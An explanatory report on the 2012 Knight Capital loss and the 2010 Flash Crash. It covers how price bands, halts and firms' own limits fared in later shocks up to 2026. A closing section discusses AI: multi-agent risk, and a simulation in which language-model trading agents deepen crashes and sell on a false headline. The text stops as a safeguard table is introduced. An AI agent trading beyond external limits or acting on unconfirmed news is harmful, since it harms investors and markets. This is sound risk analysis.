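The clearing house could have been exposed well before Knight's equity ran out, because a member that can't pay on the day its payment is due defaults even if it is solvent. The clearing house might then have recovered its money later from what remained of Knight. The 16 percent in the table is therefore better read as the point beyond which the creditors as a group would probably have lost money permanently. Knight reported on 6 August that it was still in good standing with the clearing house. Judging how close the clearing house came to a loss would require knowing how much collateral Knight had deposited and what it owed each day from 1 to 6 August.

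Other creditors had some protection too. At the end of June, Knight owed about $1.2 billion to firms that had given it cash in exchange for borrowed securities, and $550 million on similar short-term loans. These lenders held securities as collateral and could have sold them if Knight had failed. After the August loss, Knight still had roughly $600 million of equity, excluding intangible assets. In June it had held about $2.3 billion of shares, bonds and other instruments, excluding reverse mortgages it had already sold on to investors. If Knight's other assets had kept their value, a hurried sale of these holdings would have used up the equity only by losing about a quarter of their value. The lenders could have lost money, but only in a very bad liquidation.

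Futures customers were a more complicated case. Knight had bought a futures broker on 1 June, and by the end of that month it owed its futures customers $432 million. US rules require brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own, so the customers should have been able to recover it if Knight had failed. But they might have lost access to their accounts for a while. Knight had also guaranteed their payments to the futures clearing houses.

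### Whether the market could do without Knight

The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that some experts thought Knight's loss was a bigger worry for regulators than the Flash Crash, because it threatened a central firm. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, quoted this view in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012) as evidence that the industry couldn't regulate itself.

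The Flash Crash moved far more money but seems to have ruined no major firm, whereas Knight nearly failed. Knight handled about 10 percent of US share trading, so its closure could have caused trouble for the rest of the market even if it had paid every debt.

The days after the failure were a partial test of this danger. Customers moved their orders to rivals within hours, and the wider market stayed stable. The New York exchange temporarily gave Knight's duties as an assigned market maker to Getco. A 10 percent share of trading is different from a 10 percent share of the money that firms owe one another, because brokers already have connections to several firms and can usually redirect an order at once, while a lender can't replace lost money as easily.

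The test was limited because Knight kept operating and its rivals were healthy. The rivals might have been less willing to take on Knight's customers if they had used similar software and feared the same fault, or if prices had been falling as fast as in May 2010.

Later official statements described the danger without claiming that a crisis had been close. When the SEC fined Knight in 2013, Andrew Ceresney, co-director of its enforcement division, said the violations had "put both the firm and the markets at risk". The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, listed operational failures that can seriously disrupt the financial system among the seven themes of its 2013 report, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Releases Third Annual Report on Financial Stability (with Lofchie Comment)*. Demos' *Exchanges Counter Snafus Securities Trading*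 (2013) presented the council's recommendations as a response to failures like Knight's. The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury body that studies such risks, named automated trading as a key source of operational risk across all markets, according to Markets Media's *OFR Cites High Frequency Risks*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had focused on controls that could have reduced the loss.

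Knight was at real risk of failing between 1 and 6 August. Its failure could have become a financial crisis only if the loss had been larger or the sale disorderly, the clearing house had held too little collateral, and the other members had been too weak to cover the difference. Knight's equity made a larger loss or a disorderly sale less likely to hurt anyone else, and because of the private sale and the rescue, the collateral and the other members' finances were never tested.

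## How later market shocks tested the safeguards, 2013 to 2026

### How the price bands work

Limit-up-limit-down replaced the single-stock circuit breakers in April 2013. It blocks trades at extreme prices, whereas the earlier breakers paused trading in a stock only after such a trade had happened.

When a large company's share has traded at about $100 for five minutes, the two data processors that collect trades from all the exchanges average its prices over that time and set a band 5 percent either side, from $95 to $105. No exchange may let the share trade outside the band. If sellers push the cheapest offer down to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares offered at that price, unless the sellers cancel first. If any of those offers remain, the exchange that listed the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

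According to the LULD Plan website, the band is 10 percent for most smaller companies' shares and 20 percent for shares priced between 75 cents and $3. For large companies' shares, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, which the old circuit breakers did not cover.

Because the band follows the average price, it limits how fast a share can move and not how far. If the price falls steadily by r percent a minute, the five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind it, so:

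distance below the average ≈ 2.5 × r

A 5 percent band therefore stops a steady fall only when the price is dropping by about 2 percent a minute or more. (The threshold is slightly lower in practice, because the processors update the average only when it has changed by at least 1 percent.) The old breaker was about as strict on steady falls, since its trigger of 10 percent in five minutes also works out to 2 percent a minute. The band is much stricter on sudden jumps. If someone tries to sell the $100 share at $60, the band blocks the trade, whereas the breaker would have let it through and then paused trading in the share.

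Under the plan published in the Federal Register (2013), the bands deal with mistaken trades and momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, and the pauses deal with "more fundamental price moves". Recent figures suggest that the 15-second wait separates the two fairly well. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 97,195 occasions when a share reached the edge of its band. Only 10,763 of these, or 11 percent, led to a pause. The thousand or so large-company shares together had about two pauses every five trading days. The advisory committee of 2011 had complained that single mistaken trades kept halting shares for five minutes, and that problem has evidently shrunk. The counts don't measure how much damage the blocked trades would have done.

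### The bands applied to 2010 and 2012

Had the bands existed on 6 May 2010, they would have prevented the most notorious trades. Accenture was at about $40, so no exchange could have let it trade below about $38 at first, and the processors would have marked the one-cent placeholder offers to buy as unusable. The bands would also have blocked the Sotheby's trades at $99,999.99 and many of the trades between 10 and 60 percent away from the earlier price, which the exchanges let stand that evening, including sales of Procter & Gamble shares at $39.37.

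In the general fall, the Dow lost 723 points in the eight minutes to 2:47, a little under 1 percent a minute. A typical large share could have fallen at that average pace without hitting its band, though some would have hit theirs in the last minutes, when prices fell faster.

The bands would have helped Knight less. The SEC found that 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent over 45 minutes, but a stock that rises 10 percent evenly over that time never reaches a 5 percent band. Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 to over $14, or about 3.1 percent a minute if the rise was steady. A 10 percent band stops a steady rise only at about 4 percent a minute, so in principle the price could have quadrupled without a pause. The real rise was surely more uneven, and pauses in a few dozen of the 154 stocks seem likely. The router would have kept trading the rest at permitted prices, and Knight's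 problem was mostly the number of shares it traded.

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

The bands' first severe test came on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. In the minutes after the open, trading in the largest companies' shares was more than 400 percent heavier than usual. Market depth was down by more than 70 percent in those shares and by more than 90 percent in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds.

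Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while four in five such products had none. Many of the paused products evidently reopened and soon hit the edge of their price bands again.

As in 2010, part of the explanation is that market makers in funds lacked reliable prices for the shares the funds held. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the S&P 500, and pauses in individual shares would have left more prices missing. But InvestmentNews reported that the main fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time. Missing prices can't explain that fund's swings, so the cause was probably heavy selling into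 a nearly empty order book.

Some investors still got bad prices despite the pauses. One financial adviser had left stop orders about 15 percent below the market, and they executed at about 30 percent below. A seller waiting during a pause gets whatever price the reopening brings. The fund association ICI complained that the exchanges used different procedures to reopen a paused security, which added confusion when investors most needed clarity. It asked for a single procedure, with all orders going to the exchange reopening the security.

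The bands also did not trigger pauses during some of the largest falls. Shares in six of the 41 biggest companies traded more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of the six had a pause. This is probably because the day's first band is based on the opening price, however low that is, and at the time the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes. A large company's stock that opened 12 percent down could fall another 10 percent, to about 21 percent below Friday's close, before reaching the bottom of its band. The exchanges narrowed the opening bands in February 2020.

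The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index understated the market's fall. The breaker's first threshold was a 7 percent drop in the index. At their latest prices, the shares in SPY's portfolio were worth 8 percent less than on Friday, but the index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. It took prices only from each share's main exchange, and it still used Friday's close for shares that had not yet opened in New York. With live prices, the breaker would very probably have halted the market at about 9:35. It isn't clear that this would have been better, since the halt would have lasted 15 minutes and SPY had recovered to its opening price after five.

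### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker did act in March 2020, for the first time since 1997, as the coronavirus spread. It stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes on four days. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

| Date | S&P 500 down 7 percent at | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6 percent |
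| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2 percent |

The index closed above its level at the halt on only one of the four days. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) judged after the first two halts that they had produced no miraculous recovery but may have slowed the slide. A 15-minute pause could not be expected to do much more, because the pandemic that was causing investors to sell would continue after trading resumed.

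The working group, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA with advisers from six large investment and trading firms, was more positive. It concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and had done no harm. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices had been jumping from second to second, but these swings soon shrank to the level usual for that spring. After most of the halts, more shares hit the top of their price bands than the bottom, so the first move was generally upwards.

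This evidence is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts came in the first six minutes of trading, when prices are always most erratic, so prices would have been calmer by ten o'clock anyway. Another weakness is that most of the people who judged the halts also run them.

The halts worked mechanically, and much better than in August 2015. On 16 March the index was down 7 percent one second after the open, although most of its shares had not yet had an opening auction. The Chicago exchange still had to stop its futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Since October 2020, stock index futures in Chicago have reopened after a halt five minutes before shares do, to give investors a reference price.

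### Whether a halt draws prices towards it

A halt may also do harm before it begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market where investors know that trading will stop at a certain price. Investors who have borrowed money to buy shares can't reduce their positions during a halt, so they sell as the price nears the trigger. Once these optimistic investors sell, prices depend on more pessimistic ones and volatility rises sharply. This makes the price more likely to reach the trigger, which economists call the "magnet effect". The model's predictions fit the market data that Chen and colleagues examined.

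A standard approximation shows how much the extra volatility matters. If prices move at random, with no tendency up or down, the chance of reaching a trigger within a given period is:

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(d / s)]

Here d is the distance to the trigger, s is the standard deviation of the price change over the period, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index is down 5 percent, so a 7 percent trigger is two points away. If s is one point, the chance of hitting the trigger is about 5 percent. If fear of the halt doubles s to two points, the chance rises to about 32 percent.

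*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs and describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such falls. In a bank run, people withdraw money because they expect others to do so first. A trading halt can interrupt this kind of run, but investors who see the halt coming have one more reason to sell quickly.

The evidence on how the March 2020 trading halts affected the market is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls were large and accelerated towards the threshold, which is consistent with a magnet effect, where traders rush to trade before a halt. By contrast, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' world trade association, found in detailed trading records that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.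 It also found that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive immediately after reopening, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

March 2020 was a poor test for a magnet effect. The market reached the trigger after one second of trading on 16 March and after about five minutes on 9 and 12 March. Prices approached it gradually only on 18 March, over two hours. If investors had been rushing to sell before the halt that day, market depth would likely have fallen sharply. But the working group found that depth between 12:50 and 12:55, just before the halt, was close to its January level for most kinds of securities. This evidence comes from only one afternoon, but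 it counts against a strong magnet effect at a 7 percent trigger.

China's experience suggests the opposite. After heavy falls in 2015, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a market-wide breaker in early January 2016. MIT Sloan reports that it had a tighter threshold of 5 percent, halted trading on two of its first four days, and was removed soon afterwards. A fall of 7 percent closed the market for the rest of the day. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days, 4 and 7 January, and also judged the breakers unsuccessful.

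The small gap between the two Chinese thresholds may have mattered as much as the low first one. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two points would close the market for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the next trigger after 7 percent is 13 percent, six points away. With s at two points, the formula gives the market a 32 percent chance of falling far enough to reach the second Chinese threshold, but only a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the second American one. A breaker can therefore work tolerably in one market and make things worse in another. Chen raised a similar question about March 2020, asking whether the US market needed to stop so often during a real economic shock.

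### Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

A mistake at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, is a better comparison with Knight than the events of 2015 and 2020, which began with investors who wanted to sell. A trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, but typed the figure into the box for the number of units instead of the value. The system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

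Britain's two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm £61.6 million between them. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through the firm's systems:

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
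| The trading system suspended it after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Exchanges executed it | $1.4 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | about $25 billion |

A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override. The firm also had soft limits, which only produce a warning, and these failed. The trader clicked through a pop-up window with 711 lines of alerts, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and then clicked "OK" in another window to confirm an order worth about $196 billion. Knight's staff had similarly ignored 97 e-mails.

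The remaining orders went to a program that splits each one into small pieces and sells them over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. The trader cancelled everything at 9:10, 14 minutes after sending it. The drop in the main European indices lasted a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of what Knight lost.

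The firm sold $1.4 billion in those 14 minutes. It would have sold about $3.3 billion if the hard blocks and the rejections on arrival had been missing but the later suspensions had stopped the same proportion of orders. Without the suspensions as well, it could have sold roughly $24 billion. This last estimate assumes that nearly all the actual sales came from the roughly $26 billion of orders that were never suspended, which means about 5 percent of those orders were sold, and applies the same share to the full $444 billion. Sales would have been lower if buyers had run out, but prices would then have fallen much further.

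The program's slowness also mattered, because a program designed to sell everything at once would have left the trader little to cancel. When a control suspended an order, the program had no code for finding another way to sell the shares.

The staff who monitored for such errors did not help to stop this one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that one team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Another team, standing in for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The first internal e-mail about the problem went out at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had dealt with it. The trader was faster than Knight's staff partly because the trader did not have to search for the cause of the selling, which was the trader's own order and ended when it was cancelled.

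The regulators considered a hard block on a basket's total value the main protection against this kind of error. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but the London desk had none. Such a block would have stopped the whole $444 billion basket at the trader's screen. The London system had a hard limit on each company's shares in a basket, but it was $2 billion. The firm has since cut it to $250 million.

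### When the exchange's own systems failed

Two faults in the New York Stock Exchange's own systems tested the safeguards. On 24 January 2023, an employee's error with a backup system caused the exchange to skip the opening auction in more than 250 stocks. Some of them opened far from the previous day's price. Trading then paused in dozens of stocks, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades.

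On 3 June 2024 the price bands were wrong, which the exchange blamed on a technical fault at the processor that publishes them. Trading paused in about 40 stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which cost more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. Because the bands depend on a common processor, they can fail across the market at once. The exchange cancelled the Berkshire trades that day, which was the only remedy left. Cancellation seems clumsier than price bands, but it can still undo bad trades after the bands fail.

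### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many competing platforms, and no trading halt applies to all of them. The most popular contract is the perpetual future, a bet on price with no expiry date. A trader might put up $10 as collateral for a $100 position in bitcoin. A 10 percent fall in bitcoin would wipe out the $10, so the platform sells the position before that point. This forced sale, called liquidation, works like a stop order that the trader can't cancel. When many traders hold similar positions, each liquidation pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next.

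On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell 18 percent from its record high, many smaller coins fell much further, and platforms liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that liquidations on one platform, Hyperliquid, came to $2.1 billion in 12 minutes. Many positions sold for less than was needed to cover their losses, which left a shortfall of $304.5 million. Crypto platforms mostly deal with traders directly, with no broker to pay in a customer's place. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the platforms often can't recover money later, so a rule has to restore solvency immediately. Under this rule, called auto-deleveraging, the platform closes winning traders' positions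 and uses part of their gains to cover the shortfall.

Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total value of the positions Hyperliquid closed in this way at $2.05 billion and examines the five minutes from 21:16 Greenwich time, when the closures came in waves. That total is close to the $2.1 billion of liquidations, so the two figures may describe opposite sides of the same closures. Other large platforms, including Binance, also used auto-deleveraging.

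The rule contained losses in the sense that it kept the platforms solvent, but it passed losses on to traders who had bet correctly. Many of them had probably held their winning positions to offset losses elsewhere, and they lost that protection in the middle of the crash when the positions were closed. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes such closures on decentralised platforms as irreversible, so they could not be cancelled afterwards, as some trades were in May 2010.

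The crash was much larger than those in US shares, but the lack of trading halts may not be the only reason. Crypto traders also borrow far more, and the tariff news was real. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from forced selling. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven such cascades between May 2022 and October 2025, notes that public data give liquidations only as daily totals, so researchers have to infer their minute-by-minute effect from other figures. A halt on one platform would have sent traders to the others, as New York's slow mode did in 2010. A halt on all of them would have left borrowers unable to add to or close their positions while the news got worse, the situation investors fear in Chen and colleagues' model.

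The worst of it began at 5:16 p.m. New York time on a Friday, more than an hour after the city's share market had closed. Even if US shares had fallen in evening trading then, the price bands would not have applied, because they operate only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

### Overnight trading and its weaker limits

That gap now matters more. The main US exchange groups were due to start overnight trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, with sessions from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. five nights a week. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), private venues already offered overnight trading, but it accounted for only 0.8 percent of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers and sellers at night, a mistaken order will move prices much further than one of the same size during the day.

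On 5 August, the SEC approved separate price limits for the new session in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The limits are based on the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lower of those two prices, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale by 7:45 p.m. is at $102, it may trade between $80 and $122.40 overnight. During the day, a large company's share at $100 has a narrower band of $95 to $105.

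Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches the limit. The listing exchange may halt the share if it sees a need, and the halt then lasts until the session ends. The exchanges chose a 20 percent limit because private venues already used it, and they describe the arrangement as temporary until they have data from real trading.

The night limits are stricter than the daytime ones in one respect. They don't move, so a share can't lose more than a fifth of its value through a series of small falls. But they allow a sudden fall of 15 percent, which would hit the daytime band. The E-Mini has an overnight limit of 7 percent. If it fell that far and stayed there, sellers could turn to SPY, which could still fall another 13 percentage points. The same mismatch existed in 2010, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the E-Mini but SPY went on trading.

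Price bands don't apply between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. either, because the exchanges wanted prices to respond freely to companies' early-morning news. If a router malfunctioned at 8 a.m., when Knight's router began sending e-mails that no one read, its owner's controls would still be the only ones that could stop it.

### Which kind of safeguard does most

The later record suggests that the best safeguard depends on what has gone wrong. Price bands work best against absurd prices, because they act before anyone loses money and apply on every exchange. They have probably ended one-cent trades in daytime markets, except on days when the bands are faulty. No safeguard prevents a fall when investors sell because the news is bad. Market-wide halts may make the fall more orderly, but the case for them is modest and depends heavily on where the thresholds are set.

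When a program or a trader sends far too many orders, the firm's own hard limits do the most to contain the damage. Price bands would have let Knight go on buying at permitted prices, and market-wide circuit breakers would not have been triggered. Citigroup's internal controls blocked or suspended 94 percent of the order, although some of the most important controls were missing or set too high.

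Public records probably understate how much such limits achieve. When a hard block stops an entire order, there is no crash, fine or official report, so nobody outside the firm hears of it. The Citigroup order became known only because part of it got through. Brokers could report every order above a certain size that their limits reject, and regulators could publish the totals. That would show how often a block on a trader's screen has prevented another loss like Knight's, and whether the blocks are getting better.

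## What the two events are used to show about AI

Writers on AI have cited both events for years, mostly to warn about machines that act faster than people can follow. The events can also support a more reassuring conclusion, because each failure ended within an hour and no major firm went bankrupt.

### Bostrom and Scharre on speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the Flash Crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. He followed the regulators' account, in which interactions between simple programs produced a complicated result. Skilled people had given the sell program an instruction that relied on the normally sound assumption that heavy trading means many buyers. The program kept following the instruction after the assumption failed. Bostrom added that automation also helped to end the crash, because the Chicago exchange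 had installed its automatic pause in advance, knowing that people would be too slow to order one.

The later dispute over what caused the crash does not undermine the point about assumptions, because the program sold faster as traders passed contracts among themselves, whatever started the fall. The point about the pause is less certain, since the pause probably prevented a further fall but may not have caused the recovery.

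Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied the comparison to war. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) warned that opposing countries' weapons could interact as trading programs do and escalate a conflict before commanders understood what was happening. In *Army of None* (2018), he retold both the Flash Crash and the Knight loss and pointed out that regulators can impose circuit breakers on every trader, but no equivalent authority can make warring countries stop.

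The 2010 crash supports this, because Chicago's pause, unlike New York's, covered its whole market. Countries at war have no authority that can impose a pause on all of them, and no equivalent of the exchanges' power to cancel trades afterwards.

### From fast programs to groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is about groups of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. It argues that errors that are tolerable in one system can compound in a network, and cites Kirilenko and colleagues' study of E-Mini trading as part of its evidence.

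Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The Flash Crash fits none of these well, since the high-frequency traders were supposed to compete and did. It fits better with two conditions that Hammond and colleagues list as making failures more likely: feedback between systems that react to each other, and similarity between systems, which can make them all fail at once.

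Their practical complaint is that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. The complaint fits the 2010 crash, since a test of the sell program alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The danger depended on how other traders resold the contracts. The complaint applies less to the 2012 loss, because testing Knight's router alone could have revealed the fault.

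Agents that run on the same AI model may also make the same mistake at the same moment. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, by Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University, collects evidence of this for language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots. In a comparison of more than 350 such models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. In a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows how much correlation that implies:

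n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters, n_eff is the number of independent forecasters they are equivalent to, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, ρ is about 0.68. At that correlation, even 400 forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

Correlated decisions by customers could also have upset the rough balance between Knight's purchases and short sales. If customers decided independently, the typical difference between the two was about $540 million on the earlier estimate. If they had used AI agents whose choices had a correlation of only 0.1, the difference would have been about $2.2 billion, leaving Knight about four times as exposed to a general move in share prices.

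### The proposal to treat narrow systems more lightly

Some proposals to limit AI put much lighter limits on narrow systems. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) would restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay's website defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks.

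Under Aguirre's proposal, developers of AI systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable would need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. They would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. If a system clearly lacked one of the three properties, ordinary liability would apply, and a victim would generally have to show that somebody was at fault. Aguirre gives an auction-bidding program as an example of the least problematic kind of AI, because it acts alone but is neither general nor very capable. Power Peg and the 2010 sell program would fit the same description.

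But Aguirre does not claim that such programs are safe. In the essay's liability scheme, a self-driving car is an example of a narrow autonomous system. It would escape the extra liability but remain under the considerable regulation it already faces. Aguirre also compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous even though it has no will of its own, and suggests that a specialist system for virology should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions. Aguirre would also have the developer of any autonomous system guarantee limits on what it can do, state the probability of failure, and justify that figure.

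Knight could not have given such a figure for Power Peg, which it had not retested since 2005. The proposal therefore does not support leaving trading programs alone. Applied to the two events, it would have kept the existing market rules without adding to them.

### Two readings of the record

Someone who wanted to exempt narrow systems from all limits could still cite the events of 2010 and 2012 to argue that narrow programs fail in bounded, recognisable ways and can't evade a halt.

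The sell program in the Flash Crash had a limit of its own, but Knight's Power Peg did not, because it no longer kept count of the shares traded. The failures were also hard to recognise. Knight's staff misjudged the fault, and researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash.

The claim about halts is better supported. A narrow program can't invent a way around a halt, but it can use one that is already in its code. The sell program waited out Chicago's pause, while order routers, which were also narrow programs, got around New York's pauses the same afternoon.

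The opposing reading is that people and safeguards outside the programs contained both events. This fits the Knight case almost completely, since people stopped the orders and Knight's capital absorbed the loss. It fits the Flash Crash less well. Much of the recovery came from investors who were not part of any planned safeguard and bought because prices were low.

If outside safeguards did most to contain the losses, the two events are poor evidence about how narrow programs behave without them. The crypto crash of October 2025 is closer to a test of that, because the programs that closed traders' positions were narrow and no common trading halt applied across the platforms. The lack of a halt was not the only cause of the crash, but the case hardly suggests that narrow programs are harmless without outside safeguards.

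The opposing reading shows that the programs' narrowness was not enough to contain these failures, but it may still have helped. Neither program could hide its trades or move them elsewhere, so the two events offer no direct comparison with a program that could.

Knight's loss also raises doubt about using liability to control narrow systems. Liability is meant to make a firm careful by making it pay for harm. Knight bore nearly all of the loss, but it had misjudged the risk, so the prospect of paying did not make it careful enough. The market access rule did not either, which suggests that someone outside the firm needs to test its controls.

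### General models in a narrow job

The newest trading agents have features of both narrow and general systems. They run on general language models, which can also write computer code or summarise a contract, but their developers give them the narrow job of trading. Customers already use such agents to trade with real money. Wang and Saxena cite a report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents in September 2026.

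Power Peg was narrow because its code could do only one task, whereas a language model is narrow only to the extent that its operator restricts what it can access. If the model can only choose "buy", "sell" or "hold" for one stock, it is about as confined as Power Peg. If it can also run its own code or use another brokerage account, it is no longer confined in that way, even though its assigned task has not changed.

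Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had published their code. Two of the seven run code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine. None of the 15 papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the model to finish reasoning, and none of the seven code releases enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. However, none of the seven releases can send an order to a market by itself. They are research prototypes, and a firm that uses one could add the missing controls.

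Some safeguards are missing from the code or switched off. One design's description includes an agent that monitors risk, but the published code has no such agent. Another design has a cautious mode that its programmers left switched off. Wang and Saxena compare such unused code to the dormant function that caused Knight's loss. Knight's $2 million limit is a closer parallel, because it was also a safeguard that could not stop anything.

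Giving an agent a narrow job does not guarantee a small loss, either. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers could let an agent trade options. Suppose an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each. It receives $100 for the pair. If the shares become worthless, it loses $5 a share, minus the $100 it received, for a total loss of $400. If it had sold only the first option, also for $100, it would lose $9,900. Both trades belong to the same narrow task, so a limit on the agent's losses has to account for the whole position.

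### A simulated market with AI agents

Wang and Saxena also tested what happens when many such agents trade the same share. They first measured how three language models, made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, respond to prices and news. Each model saw 108 market situations three times and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. It already owned 300 shares in every situation.

The models reacted differently to price changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek's model sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had fallen 6 percent in five minutes and its position was already losing money. Google's Gemini model often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. But after a false headline about the company, all three usually sold all or nearly all of their shares. DeepSeek and Gemini did so every time, and Luna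 did so in 77 percent of cases.

Wang and Saxena then put agents with these habits into the simulated one-hour market that the account of Chicago's pause has already introduced. Each second, the price changes according to this rule:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price change caused by one share, which starts at 0.04 cents and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. The share is really worth $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is below that. If somebody sells steadily, the price therefore falls until the value traders are buying at the same rate:

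fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second, lowers the price by about $9.20, which matches the 9.2 percent crash in the simulation. Wang and Saxena chose the number of value traders and the speed of selling, which determine the size of this first crash. The useful result is therefore how much the AI agents add to it.

The simulations used between 0 and 800 agents, with 50 runs for each setting. Every setting used the same 50 sets of random noise, so any difference between two settings came from the agents or safeguards and not from luck. Each agent owned 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, because a widely used trading agent took about that long to decide in the study's tests.

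The average crash deepened from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model, and to 23.7 percent with 800. The agents sold as the price fell, and many of their orders arrived near the end of the large sale, when the price was already low. The agents' owners finished 6.9 percent worse off than investors who had kept their shares. Agents based on Gemini added much less to the crash, and those based on Luna added nothing.

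The false headline caused a crash without any large seller. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell at least 5 percent in 92 percent of the runs. The average pace of selling can't explain this. The headline reached 14 in 15 agents, so they sold about 56,000 shares over four minutes, or 233 a second. By the formula, steady selling at that pace would lower the price by only about 3 percent. But each agent sold everything in a single order, and these orders arrived in bursts. When the agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run, although 400 still did.

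### Which safeguards worked in the simulation

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards. The automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent. Both work outside the language model, so they don't depend on its judgement or have to wait for it. A further safeguard lets agents act on news only if another source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents:

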